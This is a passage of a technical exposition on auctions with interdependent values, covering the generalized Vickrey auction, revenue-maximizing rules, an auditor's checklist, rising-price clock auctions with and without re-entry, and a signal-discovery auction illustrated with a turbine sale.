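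With several rivals, the runner-up does not always determine the winner's threshold. Suppose v_1 = 2s_1, v_2 = s_1 + s_2 and v_3 = s_3, with signals of 1, 0.5 and 1.4. The values are 2, 1.5 and 1.4, so bidder 1 wins and bidder 2 is the runner-up. Bidder 1's value exceeds bidder 2's once s_1 passes 0.5, but it exceeds bidder 3's only once s_1 passes 0.7, because bidder 3's value does not fall with s_1 as bidder 2's does. The threshold is therefore 0.7 and the price 1.4. An auctioneer who looked only at the runner-up would charge 1.0. Bidder 1 would then gain by reporting 1 when her signal was 0.6, since she would pay 1.0 for an item worth 1.2 to her.

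The auction also needs a rule for breaking ties in value, and the rule can affect both truthfulness and revenue. If the item is worth s_1 + s_2 to both bidders, every allocation is efficient. Giving the item to the bidder with the higher signal is monotone, and if s_1 = 0.8 and s_2 = 0.3, bidder 1 wins and pays 0.6. Always giving it to bidder 1 is also monotone, but at the same signals she pays only 0.3, because she would win even with a signal of zero. Giving it to the bidder with the lower signal is not monotone, so no prices can make it truthful.

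The auction needs a weaker condition than single crossing as defined here. Dasgupta and Maskin require a bidder's signal to have the larger effect on her own value only at points where she and a rival tie for the highest value. Perry and Reny require only that a bidder whose value exceeds a rival's stays ahead when her signal rises or his falls. Suppose the item is worth 2 + s_1 to bidder 1 and 2s_1 + s_2 to bidder 2, where s_1 is at most 1 and s_2 at most ½. Bidder 1's signal affects bidder 2's value twice as much as her own, but his value never reaches hers, so she always wins and the efficient rule is monotone. If his value could overtake hers, the efficient rule would fail. It fails in an example from Lucier (2021), in *Auctions with Correlated and Interdependent Values*, where each bidder gives double weight to her rivals' signals and does best by reporting zero.

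### Reserve prices and bidding credits

The procedure works for any monotone rule, efficient or not. A reserve price is easy to add. If the seller in the first example refuses to sell for less than 1.6, bidder 1 also needs a value of at least 1.6 to win, which requires a signal of at least 0.65. Her threshold becomes 0.65, and she pays 1.6 if she wins.

Bidding credits can give a bidder a reason to misreport even when single crossing holds. Suppose the item is worth s_1 + s_2 to a small firm and 1 + s_1 + s_2 to a large one, and the seller favors the small firm by multiplying its computed value by 1½. Single crossing holds weakly, since each signal raises both values equally. The large firm wins when 1 + s_1 + s_2 is more than 1½ times s_1 + s_2, or when the signals add up to less than 2. If the small firm's signal is 1, the large firm wins with a signal of 0.5 and loses with 1.5. With a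 signal of 1.5 it would therefore understate, and no price can prevent this.

A credit of a fixed amount does not cause this problem, because under single crossing the difference between the large firm's value and its rival's does not shrink as the large firm's signal rises. Whichever credit the seller uses, the winner pays her true value at the threshold, without the credit.

### Signals that leave the bidder's own value unchanged

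The inequality in the proof of necessity restricts the allocation only if v(h) and v(l) differ. When two signals give a bidder the same value, either signal can give her the higher chance of winning.

Goyal and Narayanan developed this point for continuous signals under the name eventual monotonicity. In the maximum-signal model, the item is worth the highest of all the signals to every bidder. If a bidder's rival has a signal of 0.6, she values the item at 0.6 for any signal of her own up to 0.6. Her chance of winning could be ½ at a signal of 0.1, zero at 0.3 and ½ again at 0.5. If she pays 0.6 whenever she wins, she gains nothing at any of these signals and has no reason to lie. Above 0.6, her chance must never fall as her signal rises, and it must be at least as high as at any signal below 0.6. Their published 2023 version adds that a seller may need such non-monotone rules to reach efficiency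 or the highest revenue, even in the maximum-signal model.

Loiseau and colleagues give the condition for ex-post incentive compatibility with any finite set of signals. For each list of the other bidders' reports, the seller ranks a bidder's possible signals by how much the item would be worth to that bidder. The bidder's chance of winning must not fall as her signal moves up the ranking. The signals need not be numbers, and if they are, a higher number can mean a lower value.

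Their example is a country house whose condition only Bob knows. It is worth 100 to Alice if it is sound and 1 if it is not. Bob plans to rebuild, so it is worth 10 to him either way. In an ordinary second-price auction, he would report a sound house as unsound and buy it for 1. Loiseau and colleagues suggest a coin flip, which gets at least half the best possible value on average. But their general condition also allows the efficient outcome. The seller can sell Bob the house for exactly 10 when he reports that it is unsound, and otherwise sell it to Alice. Bob gains nothing from either report, so he has no reason to lie.

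This is a weak incentive. If a sound house were worth 10.10 to Bob, perhaps because he could reuse the roof, honest reporting would require him to win at least as often when the house is sound as when it is not, which would rule out the efficient outcome. If instead the unsound house were worth 10.10 to him and the sound one 10, a price of 10.05 would make him strictly prefer to be honest. A designer should not rely on a bidder's value being exactly the same at two signals without a very good reason to believe it is.

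### Raising more revenue

The generalized Vickrey auction puts efficiency first. A seller who cares more about money, and who knows how the signals are distributed, can choose a different monotone rule. Let F_i(s_i | s_−i) be the probability that bidder i's signal is at most s_i given the others' signals, and f_i its density. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen define her conditional virtual value as

φ_i = v_i(s) − [(1 − F_i) / f_i]·(∂v_i/∂s_i).

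The subtracted term reflects a trade-off. If the seller lowers a bidder's threshold slightly, he sells to her a little more often but collects a lower price whenever her signal is above the original threshold. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen prove that the average revenue of any ex-post incentive compatible and individually rational auction equals the average conditional virtual value of the winner, minus the payoff bidders would get with the lowest signal. The seller would therefore like to sell to the bidder with the highest conditional virtual value, charge the threshold price, and keep the item if all conditional virtual values are negative.

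In the first example, with independent signals uniform between 0 and 1, the conditional virtual values are 4s_1 + s_2 − 2 and s_1 + 6s_2 − 3. Each bidder's signal raises her own virtual value more than her rival's, so the rule is monotone. At signals of 0.8 and 0.3, bidder 1 wins and pays 1.15, less than in the generalized Vickrey auction. If both signals are 0.8, bidder 2 wins and pays 2.84, compared with 2.00 in the generalized Vickrey auction. Average revenue rises from about 1.04 to 1.36, and the seller keeps the item about one time in five. If the seller has the distribution wrong, he earns less than he could, but truthful reporting remains a best response as long as the rule he uses is monotone.

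Single crossing of the values does not guarantee that this rule is monotone. For correlated private values, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen show that the rule is monotone if each bidder's conditional virtual value rises with her own signal and the signals are affiliated, meaning that high signals tend to occur together. For interdependent values, they use a longer list of assumptions from Lopomo. They assume that bidders are symmetric, that signals are affiliated, and that the ratio (1 − F_i)/f_i falls as the signal rises. They also assume that a bidder with a higher signal has a higher value, and that her value is no more sensitive to her own signal than the value of a bidder with a lower signal is to his. Under these assumptions, the bidder with the highest signal has the highest conditional virtual value.

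These conditions fail, for example, when the item is worth the sum of the signals to every bidder and each signal exceeds s with probability 1/s², for s of 1 or more. A bidder's conditional virtual value is then half her own signal plus all of the others'. Raising her signal by 1 raises her own conditional virtual value by ½ and each rival's by 1, so the bidder with the lowest signal has the highest one. The best truthful auction here picks a winner at random.

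With independent private values, sellers can handle conditional virtual values that fall as a signal rises by averaging them over a range of signals, which is called ironing. Sources disagree about whether ironing works beyond that setting. Selling to the highest ironed virtual value is not always optimal when values strictly increase with a bidder's own signal, although the 2021 version of Goyal and Narayanan states that it is. In the example just given, the virtual values rise with the bidders' own signals and need no ironing, but a bidder can still gain under this rule by understating her signal. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen also explain that when a bidder's signal changes within an ironed range, her own ironed virtual value stays the same but her rivals' can change, which may change the winner.

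When the seller cannot verify these conditions, a simpler auction may be safer. In the lookahead auction, described by Lucier, the seller finds the bidder with the highest value and makes her a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The price depends on the others' reports and on the distribution, but not on her own report. With correlated private values, the lookahead auction earns at least half as much on average as any ex-post incentive compatible and individually rational auction. It earns at least as much as any such auction earns from the highest bidder, because it makes her the best offer. It also earns at least as much as any such auction earns from everyone else, because they pay at most the second-highest value, a price the highest bidder would always accept. With interdependent values, a version built on the generalized Vickrey auction earns a fixed share of the best revenue under single crossing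 and further technical assumptions.

### A checklist for an auditor

1. Get the value functions, the allocation rule, the tie-breaking rule and any reserve or credits in writing, dated before the first report arrives. The proof of truthfulness assumes that the auctioneer cannot change them afterward.
2. For each bidder, hold the others' reports fixed and raise her report from the lowest signal to the highest. She should go from losing to winning at most once, and never back. Two bidders with 101 signal levels each have 10,201 possible lists of reports, which a computer can check in full. Five bidders have more than 10 billion, so test a sample and look for a proof, such as single crossing.
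3. Run this test on the complete rule, with reserves and credits included, and at ties.
4. Find the winner's threshold against every rival, not only the runner-up, and confirm that the price is her own value there. Then vary her report above the threshold. If the price moves, the auction is not truthful.
5. Check that a loser's payment, if there is one, does not depend on her report.
6. If a bidder wins with one signal and loses with a higher one, compare her values at the two. If they are exactly equal, the rule may pass, but find out what that equality rests on.
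7. If there is a lottery, check whether a bidder who knew the draw would still report truthfully. If she would not, find out who can see the draw and when.
8. Have one simulated rival lie while everyone else is truthful, and record the largest loss to an honest winner. The ex-post guarantee does not cover this loss, so bidders should know about it before they take part.

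## Running a rising-price clock

A seller can run a rising-price clock without knowing any bidder's value function, whereas she would need to know all of them to compute the winner from sealed reports. She raises the price and announces who leaves, and the bidders work out what the item is worth. If the value functions meet certain conditions, the bidder who values the item most still wins and pays their own threshold price.

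### When a bidder should leave

At each price p on the clock, the truthful response requires a short calculation:

1. For every bidder still in, set her value equal to p. You already know the signals of the bidders who have left. The signals of those still in are the unknowns, so there is one equation for each unknown.
2. Solve the equations. The solution gives, for each bidder still in, the signal that would make her just indifferent between buying at p and not buying. Call it her inferred signal.
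3. Leave when your own inferred signal reaches your true signal.
4. When somebody else leaves, take her inferred signal at that moment as her true one, and solve the equations again for the bidders who remain.

All the bidders use the same equations, so they agree on everyone's inferred signal. *Asymmetric English Auctions Revisited* (Dubra, 2006) explains why staying in is safe. Every bidder still in has a signal at least as high as her inferred one, so if higher signals never lower anyone's value, the item is worth at least p to everybody still in. Equivalently, each bidder estimates her value as if every remaining rival had only his inferred signal, and leaves when the price reaches this cautious estimate.

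Suppose the item is worth s_1 + s_2 + s_3 to each of three bidders, whose signals are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. While all three are in at price p, each has an inferred signal of p/3. Bidder 3 leaves when p/3 reaches 0.1, at a price of 0.3. The other two then know her signal, so their inferred signals solve 2σ + 0.1 = p, which gives σ = (p − 0.1)/2. Bidder 2 leaves when σ reaches 0.5, at a price of 1.1. Bidder 1 pays 1.1 for an item worth 1.2 and gains 0.1.

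Bidder 2 could have won only by staying in until bidder 1 left, which would have happened at a price of 1.3, when (p − 0.1)/2 reached 0.6. Bidder 2 would then have lost 0.1. If bidder 3 had stayed in to win, bidder 2 would have left at 1.5 and bidder 1 at 1.7, and bidder 3 would have lost 0.5.

In the sealed second-price version of this auction, the same winner paid 1.25 and lost 0.05, because she had to base her bid on an average third signal instead of the actual one. With independent signals uniform between 0 and 1, the average price is 1.25 in both auctions, so the clock does not reduce the seller's average revenue.

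With a pure common value, all three equations are s_1 + s_2 + s_3 = p, so they have many solutions, of which p/3 each is only the most natural. The bidders have to agree on which solution to use. With two bidders and a value of s_1 + s_2, one ex-post equilibrium has each bidder leave at twice her signal. In another, bidder 1 leaves at 1.5 times her signal and bidder 2 at three times his. If bidder 1 follows the first equilibrium and bidder 2 the second, and their signals are 0.6 and 0.5, bidder 2 pays 1.2 for an item worth 1.1.

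### Bidders with different value functions

The bidders need not have the same value function. In the earlier sealed-report example, the values were v_1 = 2s_1 + s_2 and v_2 = s_1 + 3s_2, with signals of 0.8 and 0.3. Setting both values equal to p gives inferred signals of 0.4p for bidder 1 and 0.2p for bidder 2. Bidder 2 therefore leaves at 1.5, and bidder 1 would have stayed until 2.0. Bidder 1 wins and pays 1.5, the same threshold price the seller computed from the reports.

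In Maskin's three-bidder example, the values are v_1 = s_1 + ⅔s_2 + ⅓s_3, v_2 = s_2 + ⅓s_1 + ⅔s_3 and v_3 = s_3, with s_1 = s_2 = 1. Bidder 3 leaves first, at a price equal to her signal. At each later price p, bidder 1's inferred signal is (3p + s_3)/7 and bidder 2's is (6p − 5s_3)/7, and each leaves when her inferred signal reaches her actual signal of 1. If bidder 3 leaves at 0.7, bidder 2 leaves at 1.75 and bidder 1 wins. If bidder 3 leaves at 1.3, bidder 1 leaves at 1.9 and bidder 2 wins. The winners and prices are again those of the generalized Vickrey auction.

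### Why leaving on time is a best response

Birulin and Izmalkov's proof relies on two properties. Inferred signals never fall as the price rises, and at those signals no bidder who has left has a higher value than the bidders still in. Suppose all of bidder i's rivals follow the procedure.

1. If bidder i stays until everybody else has left, the last rival leaves at some price P. Every rival's inferred signal now equals his true signal. Let t be bidder i's own inferred signal at P. Her equation still holds, so v_i(t, s_−i) = P, and no rival's value at these signals is above P.
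2. Her true signal does not affect P. Her rivals see only that she is still in. They solve their equations from the price and from one another's departures, so they leave at the same prices whatever her signal is. For the same reason, t depends only on the rivals' signals.
3. If her true signal is above t, the item is worth more than P to her. Her inferred signal does not reach her true signal before the price reaches P, so the procedure keeps her in and she wins.
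4. If her true signal is below t, the item is worth less than P to her. Her inferred signal reaches her true signal before the price reaches P, so she leaves. She could still win by staying, but she would overpay.
5. Any other departure from the procedure changes her payoff only if it changes whether she wins, since a loser pays nothing. She therefore cannot gain from one.
6. At signal t, bidder i ties with her strongest rival for the highest value. By single crossing, her value is still at least as high as any rival's when her signal is above t, so the item goes to the bidder who values it most.

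Here t is the threshold signal and P is the threshold price. No step of the argument uses a probability, so the strategies remain best responses even if the bidders know all the signals from the start.

The rivals do have to follow the procedure. Suppose that, in the common-value example, bidder 3 stays until 0.9 instead of leaving at 0.3. The others conclude that her signal is 0.3. Bidder 2 then leaves at 1.3, and bidder 1 pays 1.3 for an item worth 1.2. Bidder 3 gains nothing by this, but a spiteful rival might do it anyway, and so might someone the seller has planted to raise the price.

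### Conditions on the value functions

The procedure fails if an inferred signal falls as the price rises. A bidder's inferred signal could then reach her true signal at one price and fall below it at a higher price, so she could leave too early. Several conditions on the value functions rule this out.

Maskin showed that with two bidders, single crossing is enough for a rising-price auction to have an efficient ex-post equilibrium, provided a higher signal does not lower the rival's value by too much. Single crossing is not enough with three or more bidders, and Vijay Krishna's *Asymmetric English auctions* (2003) proposes two stronger conditions and proves that either is sufficient. Both apply at signals where two or more bidders tie for the highest value.

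Average crossing requires that raising bidder j's signal raise the average of all n values by more than it raises any rival's value:

(1/n)·Σ_k ∂v_k/∂s_j > ∂v_i/∂s_j for every i other than j.

Cyclical crossing requires that the bidders can be arranged in a circle so that each bidder's signal affects her own value most, and its effect on the others' values never increases going around the circle from her.

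Average crossing is the easier condition to recognize. It holds whenever each bidder's value is the sum of a part that everyone shares, which no signal lowers, and a part that depends only on the bidder's own signal. For example, a painting's value to a buyer might be its resale price plus the buyer's own enjoyment of it. If a signal raises the shared part by a and its holder's own part by b, each rival's value rises by a, and the average over all n bidders rises by a + b/n. A seller who has reason to think values have this form can use the clock without knowing the value functions in detail.

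The clock works in Maskin's example even though the example satisfies neither of Krishna's conditions. Bidder 2's signal raises the three bidders' values by ⅔, 1 and 0, an average of 5/9, which is less than the ⅔ by which it raises bidder 1's value. *English Auctions with Ensuing Risks and Heterogeneous Bidders* (Hu, Matthews and Zou, 2015) replaces the plain average with a weighted one, and the designer may choose any positive weights that sum to one. In Maskin's example, weights of 0.15, 0.65 and 0.20 are enough.

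Birulin and Izmalkov found a condition that comes close to marking exactly where the clock works. They call the bidders who tie for the highest value the winners' circle. Generalized single crossing requires that, if the signals of any group in the winners' circle rise slightly, at least one member of the group is still in the circle afterward. Formally, for any group A in the circle, any tied bidder k outside A, and any positive increases u_j in the group's signals,

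Σ_j∈A u_j·∂v_k/∂s_j ≤ max_i∈A Σ_j∈A u_j·∂v_i/∂s_j.

If the group has one member, this is ordinary single crossing.

Testing every combination of increases would be impossible, but Birulin and Izmalkov prove that one combination per group is enough. For each group, one finds the changes in its members' signals that raise each member's value by exactly 1, then checks that no other tied bidder's value rises by more than 1. In Maskin's example, raising the values of bidders 1 and 3 by 1 each takes increases of ⅔ in s_1 and 1 in s_3, and bidder 2's value then rises by 8/9. When the group is bidders 2 and 3, bidder 1's value rises by 5/9, and when it is bidders 1 and 2, bidder 3's value does not rise. Single crossing covers the groups of one, so the example passes. Because the value functions are linear, these checks cover every list of signals.

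Birulin and Izmalkov prove that generalized single crossing is sufficient for an efficient ex-post equilibrium. They also prove that if the condition fails at any signals inside the possible range, the clock has no efficient equilibrium of any kind, whatever the distribution of signals. In the published version (2011), they therefore describe the condition as "essentially" necessary and sufficient. They say "essentially" because of a few special cases, such as when the condition fails only at the edge of the range and one bidder, who always has the highest value, never drops out.

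Another special case depends on an exact relation between signals. The item is worth s_1 + 2s_2 + 4s_3 to bidder 1, 2s_1 + s_2 + 4s_3 to bidder 2 and s_3 to bidder 3, so the signals of bidders 1 and 2 each affect the other's value more than their own. But if s_3 always equals 1 − ½(s_1 + s_2), the first two values become 4 − s_1 and 4 − s_2. Bidder 3 can then leave at zero, and bidders 1 and 2 can each leave when the price reaches their own value, which they already know. A designer cannot count on signals being related in this way, and Birulin and Izmalkov exclude the case by assumption.

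Their theorem also excludes pure common values, because the equations must have a single solution. Krishna's conditions exclude them too, because his inequalities are strict and each signal raises every bidder's value equally when values are common. Dubra covers this case with a weak inequality. If the signals of some tied bidders rise by any amount, the highest value among those bidders must be at least as high as the highest value among the rest. This always holds when everyone's value is the same.

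All of these conditions concern the most a bidder is willing to pay, which may differ from the item's expected value if she dislikes risk and the item's worth is still uncertain after the sale, as with an oil tract. Hu and colleagues give an example with two bidders whose expected values are v_i = s_i + ½s_j and whose aversion to risk grows with their own signals. If the remaining uncertainty has a variance of 2.4, the risk lowers what a bidder will pay by 1.2 times her signal, to ½s_j − 0.2s_i. The two bidders are willing to pay the same amount when their signals are equal, so the procedure has each leave at 0.3 times her signal. If the signals are 0.8 and 0.4, the bidder with 0.8 wins at a price of 0.12, although she is willing to pay only 0.04. Hu and colleagues prove that the clock has an ex-post equilibrium in which the item goes to the bidder willing to pay most, if tolerance for risk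 never falls as a bidder's signal rises and the expected values satisfy weighted average crossing.

### Three bidders for whom single crossing is not enough

Perry and Reny devised an example in *An efficient multi-unit ascending auction* (2005) in which single crossing holds for every pair of bidders and the clock still fails. The value functions are

v_1 = s_1 + s_2·s_3

v_2 = ½s_1 + s_2

v_3 = s_3

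with signals between 0 and 1. At signals of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.75, all three values are 0.75. If any one bidder's signal rises slightly, her own value rises most. But if bidders 2 and 3 both have slightly higher signals, bidder 1 overtakes them, because her value depends on the product of their signals. If both are slightly lower, she falls behind them.

| Signals | Value to bidder 1 | Value to bidder 2 | Value to bidder 3 |
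|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.59, 0.74 | 0.7366 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.3, 0.60, 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.3, 0.61, 0.76 | 0.7636 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Generalized single crossing fails at the tie. If s_2 and s_3 increase by the same small amount, the values of bidders 2 and 3 increase by that amount, while bidder 1's value increases by 0.75 + 0.6 = 1.35 times that amount.

The clock can give the item to the wrong bidder because bidder 1's inferred signal does not always rise with the price. While all three bidders are in, the inferred signal at price p is 2p(1 − p)/(2 − p), which rises to about 0.34 at a price of 0.59 and then falls. If bidder 1's signal is 0.3, bidder 1 leaves at 0.4, where the inferred signal first reaches 0.3. The formula gives 0.3 again at a price of 0.75. If the rivals' signals are 0.61 and 0.76, both stay until 0.76, and one of them gets the item although it is worth more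 to bidder 1.

A different exit rule would not help bidder 1. With a signal of 0.3, she should win when her rivals have 0.61 and 0.76 and lose when they have 0.59 and 0.74. To win in the first case, she has to stay until one of them leaves. She will then still be bidding when one of them leaves in the second case, and she could get out in time only if the two left at different prices. Birulin and Izmalkov's general proof shows that, close to such a tie, bidders 2 and 3 would almost always have to leave together in an efficient equilibrium. Bidder 1 would then win in both cases.

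The generalized Vickrey auction works in this example because the seller has all three reports before she chooses a winner. At signals of 0.3, 0.61 and 0.76, bidder 1 wins with a threshold signal of 0.2964 and pays 0.76.

### Letting bidders come back

Bidder 1 leaves too early because she cannot return once she learns from the price that her rivals' signals are high. *Essays on Auctions and Efficiency*, Sergei Izmalkov's 2002 dissertation, proposes a clock that allows bidders to re-enter. Izmalkov (2004), in *Multi-Unit Open Ascending Price Efficient Auction*, gives the full rules. Any bidder may leave or return at any price, everyone can see who is in, and the auction ends when at most one bidder is left. The remaining bidder pays the price at which the last departure took place. Whenever a bidder wants to leave or return, the clock stops and all bidders state their intentions, which they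 may revise in response to one another. A bidder who goes in and out more than a pre-announced number of times is suspended until the next stop.

The strategy is similar to the ordinary one. Each bidder estimates her value as if her rivals' signals were only as high as she has inferred. She stays in whenever this estimate is above the price and stays out whenever it is below.

In the Perry–Reny example with signals of 0.3, 0.61 and 0.76, bidder 1 leaves at 0.4 as before. While bidders 2 and 3 both stay in at price p, their inferred signals are p − 0.15 and p, so bidder 1 estimates her value at 0.3 + p(p − 0.15). This estimate is below the price between 0.4 and 0.75 and above it afterward, so she returns at 0.75. Bidder 2 leaves at about 0.758 and bidder 3 at 0.76, and bidder 1 wins at 0.76, as in the generalized Vickrey auction.

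Izmalkov proves that a clock auction in which bidders can return after dropping out has an efficient ex-post equilibrium under single crossing and signal intensity. Signal intensity applies to any group of bidders who tie for the highest value. If one bidder's signal rises and the signals of the others in the group adjust to keep their values the same, the first bidder's value must rise. Together, the two conditions are much weaker than those for the ordinary clock. If generalized single crossing holds, nobody needs to return, and the two clocks give the same result.

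Re-entry makes collusion easier. Birulin and Izmalkov point out that on the ordinary clock, a bidder can send a message only by leaving, which also ends her chance of winning. Bidders who can re-enter may signal to one another repeatedly and agree on who should win at a low price. A seller who suspects collusion should therefore allow re-entry only if the value functions require it.

Perry and Reny's paper offers another remedy, an ascending auction in which a bidder may compete differently against each rival and raise her demand as the auction proceeds. It requires single crossing for every pair of bidders whose values are equal, even when a third bidder's value is higher. Unlike re-entry, it also requires each bidder to track a separate contest with every rival.

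### Good news for one bidder that is bad news for another

So far, a high signal has usually raised everyone's value or left it unchanged, but it can also lower a rival's value. For example, a test suggesting that a tract holds oil is bad news for a company that wants gas. *Winner's bliss* (Echenique and Ho, 2026) studies auctions in which each bidder's value rises with her own signal and falls with every rival's. This reverses the winner's curse. A bidder who relies only on her own estimate and wins will find that the item is worth more than she thought, because winning suggests that her rivals' signals were low.

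Echenique and Ho show that the ordinary clock has an efficient ex-post equilibrium if two conditions hold. The main one is own-effect domination:

Σ_j ∂v_i/∂x_j > 0 for every bidder i,

where x_j is bidder j's signal. If all the signals rise by the same small amount, every bidder's value must rise, so her own signal must outweigh all the others together. The other condition is that the highest value anyone has when all signals are at their lowest must be below the lowest value anyone has when all signals are at their highest. Under these conditions, the equations for the inferred signals have exactly one solution at each price in the relevant range, and it rises with the price.

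With two bidders and v_i = 2x_i − x_j, each bidder's strategy is to leave when the price reaches her signal. If the signals are 0.5 and 0.7, bidder 1 leaves at 0.5 and bidder 2 gets an item worth 0.9 to her.

Now let v_i = x_i − 2x_j + 2, so that a rival's signal has twice the effect of one's own, in the opposite direction. With the same signals, the item is worth 1.1 to bidder 1 and 1.7 to bidder 2. If both signals equal x, both values equal 2 − x, so a bidder with signal x leaves at p = 2 − x. Under this rule, a bidder with a higher signal leaves sooner. Bidder 2 leaves at 1.3, and bidder 1 pays that price for an item worth 1.1 to her, losing 0.2. She would have done better to leave earlier, so the strategies are not an equilibrium.

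Single crossing holds in this example because a rise in a bidder's signal raises her own value and lowers her rival's, so the generalized Vickrey auction still works. Bidder 2 wins. The threshold signal above which she wins is 0.5, where the item would be worth 1.5 to her, so she pays 1.5 and gains 0.2. To win, bidder 1 would have to report a signal above 0.7 and pay 1.3, and she would lose 0.2.

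By the same calculation, no exit rule can make the clock both efficient and ex-post incentive compatible. In any such auction where losers pay nothing, the winner must pay her threshold price, which is 2 minus the loser's signal. On a clock, the winner pays the price at which the loser leaves, so a bidder with a lower signal would have to leave at a higher price than one with a higher signal, and the wrong bidder would win. A sealed-report auction avoids this because the loser's exit does not set the winner's price.

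Own-effect domination is sufficient but not necessary for the clock to have an efficient ex-post equilibrium. Echenique and Ho also consider two investors bidding for a stock that is either a growth stock or a value stock, where each investor wants a different kind. They verify directly, without using own-effect domination, that such an equilibrium exists. The result depends on an investor's value rising when both signals are equal and rise together, so that the investor with the higher signal stays in the auction longer.

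Sellers may also find the clock less profitable when a bidder's high signal is bad news for rivals. Milgrom and Weber showed that when a high signal is good news for rivals, as is usually assumed, the clock earns at least as much on average as a sealed second-price auction, provided that bidders are symmetric and signals are affiliated. In Echenique and Ho's setting, where a high signal is bad news, the clock earns no more on average than the sealed auction if bidders are symmetric and signals are affiliated, and the two earn the same if signals are independent.

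Echenique and Ho acknowledge that purely opposed interests are rare, since most sales mix shared and opposed interests. For mixed cases, Birulin and Izmalkov allow a signal to lower a rival's value, as long as raising the signals of any group of tied bidders raises the value of at least one of them. The example with v_i = x_i − 2x_j + 2 violates this condition, because raising both signals by 0.1 lowers both values by 0.1.

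### What the seller and the bidders have to know

Using a clock instead of sealed reports shifts most of the work from the seller to the bidders. With sealed reports, a bidder only needs to know her own signal to report truthfully. With a clock, the seller only has to see who is still in, but the bidders have to know one another's value functions, solve the equations during the auction and be fairly confident that their rivals are doing the same.

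Oil companies with staff who model rivals' valuations can manage the calculations, but a private collector at an art sale cannot, unless the interdependence is simple enough for a rule of thumb to approximate them.

A seller who has no idea of the value functions cannot check whether generalized single crossing holds, so she does not know whether the clock will be efficient. She can often make a reasonable judgment from the kind of item. The clock is safe if each bidder's value is the sum of a shared part and a private part. If one of three bidders profits only when the other two are both right about the item, the case resembles the Perry–Reny example, and the seller should consider allowing re-entry or using sealed reports.

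The winner also reveals less about its signal in a clock auction than in a sealed report. In the common-value example, the seller and the losers learn the signals of bidders 2 and 3 exactly, but only that bidder 1's signal is at least 0.5. A sealed report would have shown that it was 0.6. Dubra suggests that revealing less avoids disputes, because a seller who sees that the winner would have paid much more may try to renegotiate.

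To get these benefits, the seller has to make each departure public, with the bidder's name and the price, and give the remaining bidders time to recalculate before raising the price again. Shouted bids do not provide this information, because a silent bidder may be out or merely waiting. The price steps should also be small. With steps of 0.15 in the three-bidder example, the others can place the first leaver's signal only within a range of 0.05.

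## Running a clock on signals instead of prices

On a price clock, bidders must work out what the item is worth while the price rises, and a bidder who does not value it most can win if several signals together have the largest effect on a rival's value. A seller who knows the value functions can instead raise a signal level for each bidder and ask only whether her signal is at least that high. The signal-discovery auction of Gkatzelis and colleagues works this way. It does not need single crossing, and nobody has to know how likely each signal is. But the seller learns about the item's value by questioning bidders who can no longer win, and the bidder who values it most is often one of them.

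### Learning from bidders who can no longer win

In the simplest version, every signal is either low or high. Each bidder's value depends only on how many signals are high and never falls as that number rises. Suppose three firms want a used turbine and each has sent an engineer to inspect it. A high signal means the engineer found no fault. Firm A wants the turbine for spare parts, B wants a backup machine, and C wants to run it day and night, which is worthwhile only if no engineer found a fault. Everyone knows what each firm wants the turbine for, but only the firm that sent an engineer knows what that engineer found.

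| Number of high signals | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value to B | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Value to C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Best bidder | A | B | B | C |

Single crossing fails, because B's signal can matter far more to C than to B. If A and C have high signals, B is the best bidder when her own signal is low, and C is the best when it is high. An efficient seller would therefore take the turbine away from B for reporting good news. (A price of exactly 3 would keep B honest, but only because the turbine is worth the same to her either way, as the country house was to Bob.)

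The seller keeps track of q_min and q_max, the lowest and highest numbers of high signals that the answers so far allow. With n bidders, they start at 0 and n. The auction then goes as follows:

1. Pick one of the remaining bidders at random, reject her for good, and ask whether her signal is high. If she says yes, raise q_min by one. If she says no, lower q_max by one. This is a costly discovery, because she may be the best bidder.
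2. Look for a remaining bidder who is not the best at any number from q_min to q_max. Reject her too, ask her the same question and adjust the range. This is a free discovery, because the item should not go to her anyway. Repeat until there is no such bidder.
3. Go back to step 1 if more than one bidder remains.
4. When one bidder remains, the seller knows everybody else's signal. Find the lowest signal with which the last bidder would be the best, and offer her the item at her value with that signal. If that signal is low, she gets the item without answering a question. If it is high, she gets it only if she says that her signal is high.

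Step 2 can remove the last bidder, leaving the item unsold. Ties for the best bidder need a fixed rule announced in advance.

Earlier auctions also used the signals of rejected bidders. In *Combinatorial Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* (2019), the seller splits the bidders at random into losers and possible winners before looking at any signal, then estimates a possible winner's value from her own signal and the losers' signals. In the signal-discovery auction, each answer helps determine whom the seller rejects next.

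### One sale that works and one that does not

Suppose A and B have high signals and C has a low one. Two signals are high, so B should get the turbine, which is worth 3 to her.

In a sale that works, the seller draws C first. C reports a low signal, and the range shrinks from 0–3 to 0–2. A is still the best bidder at 0, and B at 1 and 2, so there are no free discoveries. The seller then draws A, who reports a high signal, and the range becomes 1–2. Only B remains. She is the best bidder at both numbers, so she would win even with a low signal. In that case, one signal would be high and the turbine would be worth 2 to her, so she pays 2 and gains 1.

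In a sale that fails, the seller draws B first. B says that her signal is high, so the number of high signals is between 1 and 3. A is the best bidder only if that number is 0, so she leaves as a free discovery. Her signal is also high, which narrows the range to 2–3. C remains, and she is the best bidder only if all three signals are high. The seller asks whether her signal is high, with a price of 10 if she says yes. She says no, and the turbine stays unsold.

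The seller cannot then go back to B. If rejected bidders had a second chance, their answers would affect whether they won, and B could again lose the turbine by reporting good news.

B wins if the seller draws both A and C before her, which happens with probability 1/3. Otherwise, nobody gets the turbine. Since the turbine is worth 3 to B, the expected value is 1. Giving it away to a randomly chosen firm would raise the expected value to 4/3 but earn the seller nothing.

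### Why the best bidder wins at least one time in five

The auction's guarantee does not weaken as more bidders join, because at most two of the rejected bidders could still be the best.

Suppose a round has just ended with m bidders remaining. Every answer has shortened the range by one, so the range now holds m + 1 numbers, and each number has one best bidder. Each remaining bidder is best at some number in the range, since step 2 would otherwise have removed them. Together they are best at at least m of the m + 1 numbers, so at most one rejected bidder can be best at a number in the range. The next costly discovery can add a second, until the seller uses the new answer to narrow the range.

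To see how often the best bidder survives, let q* be the true number of high signals and call the best bidder at that number Ann. The range always includes q*, so Ann can never be a free discovery. At most four other bidders are the best at the two numbers just below q* and the two just above. If they all come before Ann in the seller's random order, Ann is the last to remain.

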